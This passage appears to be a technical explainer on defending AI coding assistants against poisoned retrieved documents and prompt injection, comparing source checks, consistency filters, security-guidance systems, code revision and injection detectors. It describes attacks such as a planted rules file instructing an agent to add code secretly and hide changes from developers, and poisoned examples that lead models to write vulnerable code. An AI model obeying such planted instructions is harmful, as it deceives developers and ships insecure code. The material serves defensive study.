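OpenAI replied that this doesn't add much risk, since a compromised library can already run its own code. That is fair, and NVIDIA also acknowledges that the attacker needs this access first. But the delay was now in the project's own code and would stay there even if the developer later removed the library.

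A filter that checked only web pages and documentation would have missed this file, because the library created it inside the project. A filter that did read it would have found firm instructions to an AI agent, which rules files normally contain. One warning sign was the demand for secrecy, since a legitimate project has little reason to hide changes from its developers. Another was the file's absence from the project's version history, which records the files developers have chosen to add. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can change these files, watching for unexpected edits, and pinning each dependency to an exact version so that a compromised update can't be installed unnoticed.

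## Do a document's origin and its agreement with other sources help a filter?

A document's origin and its agreement with other sources both help a filter, but origin is more dependable. Checking origin means fewer people can get a bad document in front of the model, and it lets the operator remove a source that turns out to be bad. Comparing documents can expose one planted page among several good ones, but it fails when most of the pages contain the same mistake. This does happen, because developers copy insecure code widely.

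### Checking where a document came from

The rules file that misled Codex in NVIDIA's test was missing from the project's version history, and a filter could have detected that without analysing the file's text. Other origin checks use facts such as a document's publisher, its age or the library version it describes.

The simplest origin check is a list of approved sites. The system fetches pages only from those sites, which keeps out a stranger's blog post or a lookalike of a real documentation site. The entries need to be narrow, though. Approving all of GitHub lets in content from anyone with a free account, so an entry should name a particular project or owner.

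Version matching deals with outdated advice. The system reads the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of each installed package, and fetches the official documentation for that version. This keeps the model from copying a function that the library has since removed or changed. But if the project uses an old release, the matching pages may recommend an unsafe practice, as years of `yaml.load` tutorials did. It makes sense to take instructions from the matching version and security warnings from the newest one.

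Pinning protects a reviewed file against later changes. The system stores the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and rejects any version whose hash differs. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key published the file, and it exposes copies that someone altered in transit. Neither method shows that the original content was safe. Gumbley and Ryan point out that MCP, the interface that documentation servers use, doesn't verify the integrity of tools by default. They advise teams to vet these servers and rules files as carefully as the libraries they install.

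A registry check looks up every package name in a document. It would have caught the unregistered packages in the llms.txt files that Schneier described. Since an attacker may already have registered the name, the check should also cover the package's age, its download count and whether it links to the expected project.

The last option is to ignore pages and packages until they are, say, a week old, which gives other people time to report malicious ones. Some package managers can already refuse releases younger than a set age. The delay also holds back fixes for newly discovered flaws, so those fixes need an exception. Waiting doesn't stop a payload that the attacker switches on later, such as the DNS record in the 0DIN demonstration.

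Researchers have tested few of these checks on knowledge bases. Of the four defences that Xu and colleagues found at the storage stage, only two control what gets in or record where it came from. A milder approach lets origin affect the ranking. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), another survey, describes RAGRank, which adds a source's authority to its retrieval score, so an obscure page can still appear but ranks lower.

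The product settings described earlier mostly control how web text arrives, not which sources it comes from. OpenAI's advice to treat search results as untrusted is sensible, but it doesn't replace a source list because it applies equally to a library's official manual and a stranger's blog. GitHub's content exclusion for Copilot does select by origin, but the company using Copilot has to name what to exclude.

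### When the trusted source is the problem

The main objection to filtering by origin and agreement is that attackers can poison reputable sources too. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker who never touches the victim's system but publishes flawed code in a public repository or dataset and waits for someone to copy it into a knowledge base.

Reputable sources also spread flaws that nobody planted. Akhoundali, Rietveld, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one path-traversal flaw in a short piece of Node.js code for a simple file server. The oldest copy they found was posted on GitHub in 2010. By 2015 the code was in documentation by Mozilla's developer community, where the flaw went unfixed until 2022. The code also appeared in several programming courses and in Stack Overflow answers, one of them on a page with more than 758,000 views. The researchers confirmed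 the flaw in 1,756 open-source projects by exploiting it automatically in test copies.

Developers warned in comments on the original snippet in 2012, 2014 and 2018 that it was vulnerable, but others replied that it was safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think those who called it safe had tested it with a browser or a common command-line tool, both of which hide the flaw by cleaning up a web address before sending it. A list of trusted sources that included Mozilla's documentation would have let this code through for about seven years.

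Origin checks still limit who can plant harmful content. Anyone can publish a web page, but to poison an approved project an attacker has to get a change past its maintainers or take over an account. If the knowledge base stores the source and version of every entry, the operator can also delete everything from a bad source at once. The other two storage-stage defences in the survey by Xu and colleagues help find that source by tracing a harmful answer back to the passages responsible.

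Withdrawing a flawed document does not remove copies of its code. Correcting Mozilla's page did not fix the copies on Stack Overflow, so an operator would also have to search other sources for near-identical code. Programs the assistant has already written also keep the flaw unless the operator can trace them, which requires a log of the documents that went into each answer.

A good reputation therefore shouldn't exempt a document from checks on its content. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, give a rule that combines the two:

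```
block if p >= 1 / (1 + r × d)
```

Here p is the estimated probability that the document is malicious, and r is how many times worse it is to miss a malicious document than to block a good one. The distrust factor d starts at 1 for a new source. It can fall to 0.25 as reviewers confirm good documents from that source, or rise to 20 as they confirm bad ones. If r is 5, the system blocks a document from a new source when p reaches 17%. The threshold is 44% for the most trusted source, so the system still blocks an obviously malicious page from it, and 1% for the least trusted.

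Kumar and Sahaym say their experiment doesn't show how well such trust scores work. They assigned the sources themselves, and the source label alone perfectly separated planted documents from clean ones, which it wouldn't do in a real attack.

### What approved lists cost

A list of trusted sources is easiest to write for popular libraries, whose official sites are well known. But models need the least help with these libraries, because their training data contains many examples of them. For a new or obscure library, the only useful page may be the author's own repository or a single blog post, and a strict list is likely to omit both.

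The loss can be large. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) found that retrieving documentation for less common libraries improved models' correct use of them by 83% to 220%. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarises the same study, which covered 1,017 library interfaces and found that accuracy fell from 66–82% to 22–39% when the documentation's code examples were removed. So a filter that kept an unknown site's explanations but removed its code would still lose much of the benefit.

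Approving the official documentation of every package the project already uses can reduce this drawback. The developer has already agreed to run that package's code, so reading its manual adds fairly little risk. This doesn't help a developer who is still choosing a library, and it assumes that the installed package is not a lookalike.

### Comparing the documents with each other

When a model reads all its documents in one prompt, a bad document can still change the output even if most of the others are good. In the tests by Gadey and colleagues, one poisoned entry among three was enough to put the intended flaw in 80% to 93% of the programs. In question answering, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its attacks still succeeded at high rates when about 20% of the retrieved texts were poisoned.

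In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved documents into groups and have the model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can spoil only its own group's answer. Their system, RobustRAG, counts the keywords in these answers and writes the final answer from the most frequent ones. On factual questions, this cut attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%. Xiang and colleagues stress that useful, benign passages must outnumber malicious ones.

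Counting keywords works for a short answer such as "Mount Everest", but not for code, because the most frequent words in several programs don't form a working program. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) suits code better because it uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep. The model first answers the question once from each document, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The filter then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model writes its final answer from that set.

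Suppose the system retrieves five snippets, A to E, for the log-download endpoint and writes a trial program from each. It compares the programs by requesting a file outside the log folder from each one.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | Largest set that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is poisoned | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | sends the file | A, B, C, D |
| A, B and C share a common mistake | sends the file | sends the file | sends the file | refuses | refuses | A, B, C |

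In the first case, E contradicts all the others and the filter drops it, but this requires running the main model six times instead of once. In the second case, the filter removes D and E, the only safe snippets. Without a filter, the model would at least have seen both.

The second case is realistic. A search for a simple Node.js file server could easily have returned the GitHub snippet, the Mozilla page and a Stack Overflow answer, all with the same flaw. Counting the model's own judgment as another source might not have helped either. When Akhoundali and colleagues asked older chatbots for such a server, 76 of 80 programs were vulnerable, and 56 of 80 were vulnerable even when the request specified a secure server.

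The example also makes the method look better than it is, because it supplies exactly the right test. A model that compares only the text of two answers may find no contradiction between the safe and unsafe programs, since both are plausible ways to send a log file. A system that has the right test can reject every program that fails it without holding a vote, and it also gets the second case right.

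Comparing documents is more useful when the filter can detect that they differ but can't determine which is right. For example, if four guides install one package and a fifth installs another with a similar name, the fifth deserves suspicion.

#### How well comparison works in tests

The published tests mostly use factual questions. Shen and colleagues retrieved ten documents per question and put a prompt injection in the top-ranked one. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 49% correctly without a defence and 70% with the contradiction filter. With no attack, the filter lowered accuracy only from 77% to 76%.

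The filter did far worse when Kumar and Sahaym planted five passages per question and gave their own version of it ten candidates. On general-knowledge questions, it missed 93.5% of the planted passages and blocked 45.8% of the clean ones, probably because the planted passages all supported the same false answer and so often formed the largest consistent set. The test used only 40 questions per subject. It also broke an assumption of the method, whose main theoretical guarantee covers attackers who control at most a fifth of the documents, though a real attacker could control more.

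If two sets are equally large, Shen and colleagues keep the one with the higher-ranked documents. This makes sense for a web search engine that favours established sites. But in a code knowledge base, rank only measures similarity to the request, so a document poisoned to target that request may well rank first.

TrustRAG, another published defence, takes nearly the opposite approach and treats a cluster of very similar passages as a sign of planting. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, it caught every planted passage on general questions but also removed 14.9% of the clean ones. On financial documents, it removed 66.5% of the clean ones. Legitimate solutions to the same programming task also tend to look alike, so a coding assistant could lose clean passages in the same way.

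Checking for consistency can also be slow. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, added a language-model check as the last of three layers. The check cut the success rate of attacks adapted to the defence from 32% to 15% on one set of questions, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query. That delay might be acceptable for an agent that works alone for an hour, but not for a developer waiting for a quick answer.

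### Picking a close match at random

If a retriever always returns the closest match, an attacker knows that a malicious document has to rank first. Lin and colleagues suggest taking the second-closest match instead, or a random one of the closest few, but no one seems to have published a test of this.

By their figures, the Jina retriever ranked the right function first for 79% of requests and in the top five for 91% when the knowledge base was clean. A random choice from the top five would therefore return the right function for about 18% of requests (91% divided by five). The table also shows how often the model would get a vulnerable example.

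| Choice of example | Right function, clean knowledge base | Vulnerable example, one poisoned document | Vulnerable example, five poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match | 79% | 38% | 41% |
| Random from the closest three | 26–30% | at most 33% | 44% |
| Random from the closest five | 18% | at most 20% | not measured |

The percentages for the closest match are measurements, as is the 44% average share of vulnerable code among the three closest matches. The rest follow from the ranking figures, or from the fact that a random choice among three or five documents picks a single poisoned one at most a third or a fifth of the time.

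Against one poisoned document, choosing from the five closest matches would at least roughly halve the risk. But an attacker can cancel this benefit by planting more poisoned documents. With five of them, choosing from the three closest matches would return vulnerable code slightly more often than taking the closest match. Always taking the second-closest match looks even worse for relevance, because the right function ranked second for at most 12% of requests.

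The loss of relevance is severe on these figures. The retriever would find the right function 18% of the time, close to BM25's 14%, and CodeLlama's code barely resembled the reference when it used BM25. The real loss is probably smaller, because this knowledge base contained the exact function each request described, whereas an ordinary one may hold several equally useful examples and no exact match.

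The closest thing to a test is by Shen and colleagues, who also tried random sampling, but on factual questions. Their system drew 20 small samples from 50 documents, favouring the higher-ranked ones, and answered from each sample before applying the contradiction filter. On one set of questions without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.6% with this method and 65.4% when it read all 50 documents together. When the top-ranked document was attacked, the scores were 60.8% and 30.2%. Random sampling evidently doesn't have to ruin accuracy, but this system compared 20 answers before settling on one, whereas the assistant in Lin and colleagues' proposal would use whichever single example it drew.

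## What should the system do with a document it has flagged?

If a safe document covers the same task, the system should use it in place of the flagged one. Otherwise, the system can repair the flagged code or add security advice. Both options keep more of what the developer needed than dropping the document would, but they also leave more risk.

### Five responses to one flagged function

Suppose a filter flags the unsafe log-download function, which builds a file path from whatever name a visitor sends. The system has at least five options.

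| Response | What the developer loses | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it and take the next result | Useful details, if the next result fits less well | Flaws in the next result, and the model's own mistakes |
| Cut the unsafe lines | The step that locates the file | The model may fill the gap with the same flaw |
| Keep it with a warning | Very little | The model may copy the code anyway |
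| Replace it with a repaired version | Time, and any details that the repair changes | The repair may be incomplete |
| Keep it and add security guidance | Time, and space in the prompt | The model may copy the code anyway, or get advice about the wrong weakness |

Dropping the flagged function works best when the next result is a safe version of the same function. When Gadey and colleagues supplied such replacements, CodeLlama wrote 25 flawed programs out of 85, down from 79. A real knowledge base may not contain a safe version, so the next result could solve a different problem or have the same flaw, and the filter has to check each replacement. If several fail, the model should probably work without an example, since agents in the web-application test by Sun and colleagues did slightly better with no example than with a bad one. Dropping is also the clearest choice for a page with planted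 instructions or a suspicious package name, because a warning would leave the harmful text in the prompt.

Cutting the unsafe part leaves something like this:

```java
String path = folder.getAbsolutePath() + File.separator + /* removed */;
FileInputStream fis = new FileInputStream(path);
```

Deleting the flawed code doesn't add the check that the function lacks. The obvious way to fill the gap is with the file name, which recreates the flaw. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a repair removes a call to the weak hash function MD5 but then stores the password as plain text. A scanner that looks only for known bad patterns would pass the result. Deletion makes more sense when the flaw is a separate setting in a longer example, such as a line that turns off certificate checks.

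A warning does little harm if the flag was wrong, so it suits doubtful cases, such as a fragment whose safety depends on code the filter can't access. It should explain the flaw and how to fix it, not just name the type of weakness. In *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026) tested both kinds of information on flawed code that a model had written. Telling GPT-4 the type of weakness raised the share of flaws it fixed by 8 to 13 percentage points across three datasets, while showing it forum discussions that explained similar problems raised it by 23 to 59 points. A warning on a retrieved example might work differently, but an explanation at least gives the model something to act on.

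The system can repair a flagged document, keeping the example while trying to remove the danger. In tests for *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, models repaired 77% of insecure snippets, and larger models did better. Suppose those repairs make a poisoned document as harmless as a safe replacement, while the other 23% stay as harmful as before. Using CodeLlama's figures from *CodePoisonRAG*, about 44% of the programs would be flawed, compared with 93% without a defence and 29% with safe replacements. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies of different code.

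The system should check that a repaired function no longer contains the bad pattern and that it now includes the defence it lacked. For the log-download function, the system should confirm that the new code resolves the path and confines it to the log folder. If the document is in a stored knowledge base, the system can do this once, before any developer asks for it.

### How CodeGuarder chooses its advice

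CodeGuarder, the framework in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, takes the advice it adds to the prompt from about 12,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, which it processes in advance. For each pair, a language model describes what the code does, what caused the flaw and how the fix works, with short code examples of the cause and the fix. CodeGuarder searches the descriptions of what the code does because a developer's request describes a task, which is hard to match to a vulnerability report's description of a bug.

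When a request arrives, CodeGuarder takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the request into sub-tasks. For the log download, these might be reading the file name, building the path, opening the file and sending its contents.
2. For each sub-task, the retriever finds the two entries whose described function is most similar.
3. CodeGuarder scores each sub-task by adding up the weights of its entries, and keeps the five sub-tasks with the highest scores.
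4. It adds those sub-tasks to the prompt, each followed by its advice.

```
score(sub-task) = sum of w(entry)
prompt = request + retrieved code + kept sub-tasks with their advice
```

The weight w reflects how often each type of flaw appeared in an earlier study of code from 13 language models. Null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing, get 0.40, and buffer overflows get about 0.26. Types the study didn't list, such as path traversal, get 0.01. In a long request that also handles memory, advice on file paths would therefore be among the first that CodeGuarder discards.

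The researchers tested CodeGuarder with four models on CyberSecEval, a set of coding tasks from Meta that comes with its own static analyser. They poisoned the knowledge base with the five vulnerable examples that best matched each request. The table shows the average vulnerability rates.

| Knowledge base | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Poisoned | 49.4% | 33.5% |

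The paper reports that the share of programs passing the analyser rose by 20.12% with the clean knowledge base and 31.53% with the poisoned one. These are relative increases, equivalent to 12 and 16 percentage points. The models also did slightly better on two sets of general programming tests, so the extra text didn't seem to impair their general programming.

Splitting the request made the biggest difference. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's share of secure programs fell from 76.4% to 68.6%, while removing only the scoring step lowered it to 74.1%. CodeLlama did best with about ten entries of advice and slightly worse with 14, so more advice didn't always help.

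The benefit also varied widely by type of weakness. With DeepSeek-V3, CodeGuarder prevented 89% of one group of buffer errors but only 8% of path-traversal flaws. The low weight for path traversal may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the result, because CodeGuarder prevented 36% of SQL injection flaws, which have the same weight.

### What RESCUE and SEEK add

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) shortens its security material, 704 real vulnerabilities and their fixes in Python, C and C++, before using it. A language model summarised the examples of each CWE type in batches of up to ten, then summarised the summaries until it had a single guideline for each type. A separate program reduced each code example to the statements closely connected with the fix, which cut the average secure example from 91 lines to 17.

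To choose advice, RESCUE first has the model write a draft program and analyse what could go wrong. It ranks CWE types by how well they match the analysis, and separately by the library functions that the draft calls. It combines the two rankings with this formula:

```
score = sum of 1 / (rank + 60)
```

RESCUE counts a ranking for a CWE type only if the type is in that ranking's top ten and matches closely enough, so a request with no obvious security risk may get no advice. It then chooses code examples from the best four types in the same way, but adds a third ranking by similarity to the draft.

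Shi and Zhang tested RESCUE on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 security-sensitive tasks with functional tests and a CodeQL scan. Averaged over six models, RESCUE raised the share of programs that both worked and passed the scan by 6.3 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3, the share rose from 64.6% to 69.7%. They also gave three smaller models the original security examples without shortening them. Those models scored 10 to 11 points lower than with RESCUE, and two of them did worse than with no advice, so simply pasting secure code into the prompt can make results worse.

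*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, October 2026) attaches 964 real flaws and their fixes to a map of 969 weakness types, which follows the CWE list's branching from broad weaknesses to specific ones. A planner model predicts which weaknesses a request is likely to cause and sketches the flawed code. SEEK then searches those types and their direct subtypes for similar flaws, going one level further down if it finds none. A second model discards irrelevant results and can have the planner try once more. If nothing relevant remains, SEEK sends the request without advice.

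On CodeGuard+ with Gemma 4 31B, SEEK raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 64.7% to 77.4%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 93.6% to 89.6%. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, SEEK scored 69.6% and RESCUE 65.1%. The map accounts for only part of Gemma's improvement, because searching the whole collection without it still gave 73.4%.

SEEK also has the highest score in the SEEK paper's comparison on CyberSecEval, at 79.45% against 79.40% for CodeGuarder. The scores are weak evidence of which is better, because CodeGuarder's result came from Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than any that SEEK used. SEEK is slow, taking roughly 20 to 32 seconds per request.

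RESCUE and SEEK supply security knowledge without any ordinary retrieved code, so their tests don't show what happens when the advice conflicts with a bad example. The tests of CodeGuarder and a newer system, CAT-RAG, do show this. In *Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval*, Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026) sorted advice into about ten categories per language, such as file handling, and had a model choose as many as each request needed. They report that security on CyberSecEval improved by 23.57%, compared with 12.11% for CodeGuarder, with 41.71% less extra text in the prompt and better resistance to poisoned knowledge bases.

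Security advice can contain mistakes. Abazar and colleagues' "secure" file-opening example checks only that the requested path begins with the permitted folder's path. If that folder were `/srv/logs`, the check would also accept files in `/srv/logs-private`. CodeGuarder's sample advice is to replace C's `strcpy` with `strncpy`, which limits the number of characters copied but can leave out the zero byte that marks the end of the text. A filter that adds guidance therefore needs to check that guidance as carefully as it checks retrieved documents.

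Advice may also help less in large projects. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 105 tasks from real Java repositories. Adding general security rules to the prompt often led to code that wouldn't compile, and it didn't reliably prevent flaws. The rules were the same for every task, so advice chosen for each request might do better. But the tasks were hard even without the rules, and no model produced working, secure code more than 8% of the time.

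### Guidance beside a poisoned document

*CodePoisonRAG* is a much tougher test of CodeGuarder because each poisoned document closely matched one request. CodeGuarder left 84 of the 85 poisoned documents in the prompt, and the attack still succeeded 40% of the time with Qwen, 60% with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 71% with CodeLlama. A second LLM judge put the attack's success rate with Qwen at 61%.

The defence also raised the average request from 1,238 tokens to 2,236 and from 5.2 seconds to 9.2. Part of the increase came from longer answers, which grew from 472 characters to 1,437.

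No published study seems designed to compare guidance with removing the bad document, but Gadey and colleagues ran CodeLlama under both conditions, so their results allow a rough comparison. This table shows the number of flawed programs for most of the weaknesses they tested.

| Weakness | Programs | Poisoned document | Poisoned document with guidance | Safe replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer and input flaws in C | 20 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
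| Path traversal | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| SQL injection | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Command injection | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| All ten types | 85 | 79 | 60 | 25 |

Replacing flagged documents with safe ones prevented 54 flawed programs, while guidance prevented 19. Guidance did better only for command injection, where it prevented one more flawed program than replacement did. However, the comparison is tilted toward replacement because every poisoned document had an ideal substitute.

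Guidance is probably weaker because it leaves a complete but insecure solution to the developer's task in the prompt. The advice describes a general principle or the fix for some other function, so copying the insecure example is easier than working out how the advice applies. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models sometimes add a superficial check while keeping the flaw. On a code-similarity scale from 0 to 1, CodeLlama's programs scored 0.62 against the poisoned documents without guidance and still 0.50 with it. Guidance can also fail because the retriever found advice about a different weakness, and removing the document avoids both problems.

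CodeGuarder's results seem to contradict this. With a poisoned knowledge base, guidance brought the vulnerability rate down to 33.5%, below the 39.2% from a clean knowledge base without guidance. But poisoning had added only about 10 percentage points to the rate in that experiment, so a perfect filter could have lowered it by no more than that, while guidance could also prevent mistakes the models would have made anyway. In *CodePoisonRAG*, the poisoned documents added 64 points with CodeLlama, so removing them could prevent much more.

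The two methods also work together. In CodeGuarder's own test, combining guidance with a clean knowledge base gave a vulnerability rate of 26.9%, lower than either gave alone. If the extra time is acceptable, the system should therefore both drop the flagged document and add guidance.

If the flagged document has no replacement, the system could describe it to the model instead of showing it. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) turns retrieved examples into short written instructions, partly because smaller models may copy code without adapting it. A filter could likewise tell the model which library functions the log-download code calls, in what order, and which check it lacks. This could work poorly for an unfamiliar library, since models use such libraries much less accurately when the documentation has no code examples.

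### Revising the program afterwards

Security advice can also come after the model has written its code. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn's SOSecure searches Stack Overflow for answers and comments that discuss security problems in similar code. It gives the model the five closest discussions, and the model can then revise its code or leave it unchanged. The search matches words rather than meanings because forum warnings often concern an exact name or setting, such as `shell=True`.

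The main test used 240 Python programs from real conversations with language models. Two static analysers had flagged every program. After GPT-4 revised the code using the forum discussions, the analysers no longer reported 96.7% of the flaws, compared with 41.2% when it revised without the discussions. The analysers found no new flaws in either case. On a smaller set of C programs, the system fixed 73.3% of the flaws but had trouble with path traversal.

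These results may look better than they are, because a flaw counted as fixed once the analysers stopped reporting it. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn didn't systematically test whether the revised programs still worked, although they inspected ten from each dataset and found no problems. Such tests matter because a revision can break a program. Shi and Zhang tested Codexity, another system that revises finished code, using alerts from a static analyser. It raised the share of programs that passed the security scan by an average of 6.1 percentage points, but the share that worked fell by 7.4 points. The share that did both fell by 1.7 points.

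Revision can catch flaws from any source, including the 25 that CodeLlama produced with safe examples. It also gives the checker a whole program to examine instead of a fragment. But SOSecure brings more untrusted text into the system. It accepts a discussion if the answer or one of its comments has at least one upvote, and some of the advice it retrieved about encrypted connections was out of date. Forum comments can also mislead, as when some people insisted that the flawed Node.js file server code that Akhoundali and colleagues traced was safe. The retrieval filter should check the discussions SOSecure retrieves too.

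Revision works best when added to filtering, because planted instructions can cause harm before there is a finished program. It also combines well with earlier guidance. Abazar and colleagues describe a previous study, SecGuide, in which retrieving guidelines and having the model criticise its own code worked about equally well, and using both reduced insecure code further.

### Telling the developer and allowing an override

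No published study seems to have tested how a coding assistant should report that it has withheld a document. At a minimum, the developer needs to know what is missing, why, and what the assistant used instead. For the log-download function, the notice could look like this:

```
Withheld 1 of 5 results: example.com/log-download
Reason: line 14 opens a file named in the web request without
        restricting it to the log folder (path traversal, CWE-22)
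Used instead: the web framework's official file-download guide
[View page]   [Use for this request]
```

If the system gives a specific reason for flagging a document, rather than just "Blocked for security reasons", the developer can spot a false alarm. For example, a developer who knows that another part of the program already checks the file name can see at once that a warning about an unchecked file name doesn't apply.

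Developers will soon ignore the notices if the assistant interrupts them for every page it withholds. If it found a good replacement, a log entry is probably enough. It should notify the developer when it found no replacement, or when the developer asked for that particular page.

The notice should appear outside the conversation that the model reads. Otherwise, any text quoted from the page could enter the prompt on the next turn, which would defeat the filter. Even a page's title can contain planted instructions, so the filter itself should write the notice and identify the page only by its address.

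An override should release one version of one flagged document for one request. The system can store the document's hash, so a changed document needs a new decision. Only a person should be able to approve the release, because an agent that has read planted instructions might approve it on an attacker's behalf.

What happens next should depend on why the filter flagged the document:

- **For flawed code**, the system can release the example with guidance about the specific weakness, then check the finished program for it.
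- **For a suspicious package**, the developer should confirm the exact name and publisher before the agent installs anything.
- **For suspected planted instructions**, the developer can read the page and copy out the useful part. If the model must read the whole page, it should do so without permission to run commands or access passwords and keys.

A company may want to disable the last of these overrides, but blocking all of them would hinder legitimate security work. For example, a developer writing a test to prove that an endpoint rejects path traversal may need to see the unsafe function exactly as it is.

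## How often do filters block useful guidance?

Filters block useful guidance anywhere from almost never to most of the time, depending on the filter and the text. The best recent prompt-injection detectors flag about 1% or less of ordinary text. But one detector with a near-perfect score on its main test blocked almost a third of harmless text about security, the kind developers need to write secure code.

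### The harmless documents most at risk

Hard benign examples contain the same words or code as harmful documents, but are harmless because of their purpose or where the developer will use them.

| Harmless document | What looks dangerous | Why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Guide that shows a flaw beside its fix | The unsafe log-download function, printed in full | The page warns readers not to use it |
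| Vulnerability advisory | A description of an attack, sometimes with sample code | It lists the affected versions and the fix |
| Cache code that uses MD5 | A hash function too weak for passwords | The hash only labels a cache entry and protects nothing |
| Set-up notes for a local test | `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checks | The program connects only to the developer's own machine |
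| Command reference | Words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass" | They are ordinary names for options and settings |

A code scanner could flag any of the first four. A prompt-injection detector is more likely to flag the advisory or the command reference.

The MD5 example is easier to resolve than the certificate example. Python lets a programmer declare that a hash has no security role by writing `hashlib.md5(data, usedforsecurity=False)`, and Bandit doesn't flag MD5 when that setting is present, though older snippets don't have it. Resolving the certificate example depends on what the developer is building.

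*InjecGuard* (2024) gives the usual explanation for the last row. Attacks often contain words like "ignore", so a detector can learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of an attack. The paper introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain these trigger words.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, categorized a sample of their detector's false alarms on NotInject. Technical instructions made up 30% and discussion of security or computer platforms made up 26%, so over half of the sample was the kind of text common in programming documentation.

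### A near-perfect score that hid the problem

Researchers often summarise a detector with its F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An F1 score of 1 means the detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. But the score depends on the harmless texts in the test. If they are easy to classify, a high F1 is weak evidence that the detector will handle harder ones correctly.

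The best of three detectors trained for *PIDS-Bench* reached an F1 of 0.988 on the main test, where it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But when the researchers gave it 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics, it flagged 31.4% of the 872 from public collections and 48.1% of the 600 they had written to be difficult. Mislabelled attacks can't explain much of the higher rates, because two people who checked a sample of 200 prompts agreed on all but one.

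The researchers tried the full range of thresholds for all three detectors, but none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. The lowest average false positive rates that kept F1 at 0.95 were between 23% and 28%. In one training run, the best detector gave about a third of the hard prompts a score of 0.9 or more out of 1, as high as its scores for real attacks. A threshold high enough to let these prompts through would also let many attacks through.

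Extra training helped mainly with the prompts that the researchers had written. When they retrained the best detector with 419 similar harmless examples added, its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on those prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A second detector improved more on the public prompts, from 46.1% to 39.0%. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. The researchers didn't try adding examples that resembled the public prompts, which might work better.

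The wording of instructions explains part of the problem. The best detector flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to run a script, and 25% of the others. The surrounding text also mattered. The detector flagged 72% of hard prompts when the researchers wrapped them in JSON, which many tools return, and 80% when they padded them with other text. Retrieved documents often reach a filter in one of these forms.

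These rates don't directly predict how many web pages a coding assistant would lose to filtering. The benchmark uses prompts rather than retrieved pages, and the researchers chose the hard prompts for their topics. Two of the detectors flagged ordinary code much less often, at 0.4% and 2.9% of harmless samples.

### Web pages and tool results

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on material closer to what an agent reads. One set contained 7,504 pieces of ordinary text from web pages, business emails and README files. Liu also collected tool results from AgentDojo's office tasks and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. To ensure these results were harmless, Liu ran each task's correct sequence of tool calls with no attack present.

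The table shows false positive rates for five of the detectors. In the last column, an office task counts as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's results.

| Detector | Ordinary text | Office tool results | Customer-service results | Office tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 17.5% |
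| PromptGuard 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Many of the false alarms were unrelated to security words. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that read only "Password updated." Liu left two other detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every piece of README text.

A detector with a low false positive rate can still have good recall. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless results, Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the attacks on the office tasks and all of those on the customer-service tasks. But it caught only 38% of those in BIPIA, which includes emails, tables and code questions. Liu attributes this to detectors working best on text in the same form as their training data. A detector trained on agents' tool results may therefore do worse on forum answers.

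The false alarm rate also depends on the topic of the text. PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.1% of Liu's ordinary text but 10.2% of the public security prompts in *PIDS-Bench*. A company that tested it only on ordinary pages would underestimate its false alarm rate on security prompts by a factor of about 100.

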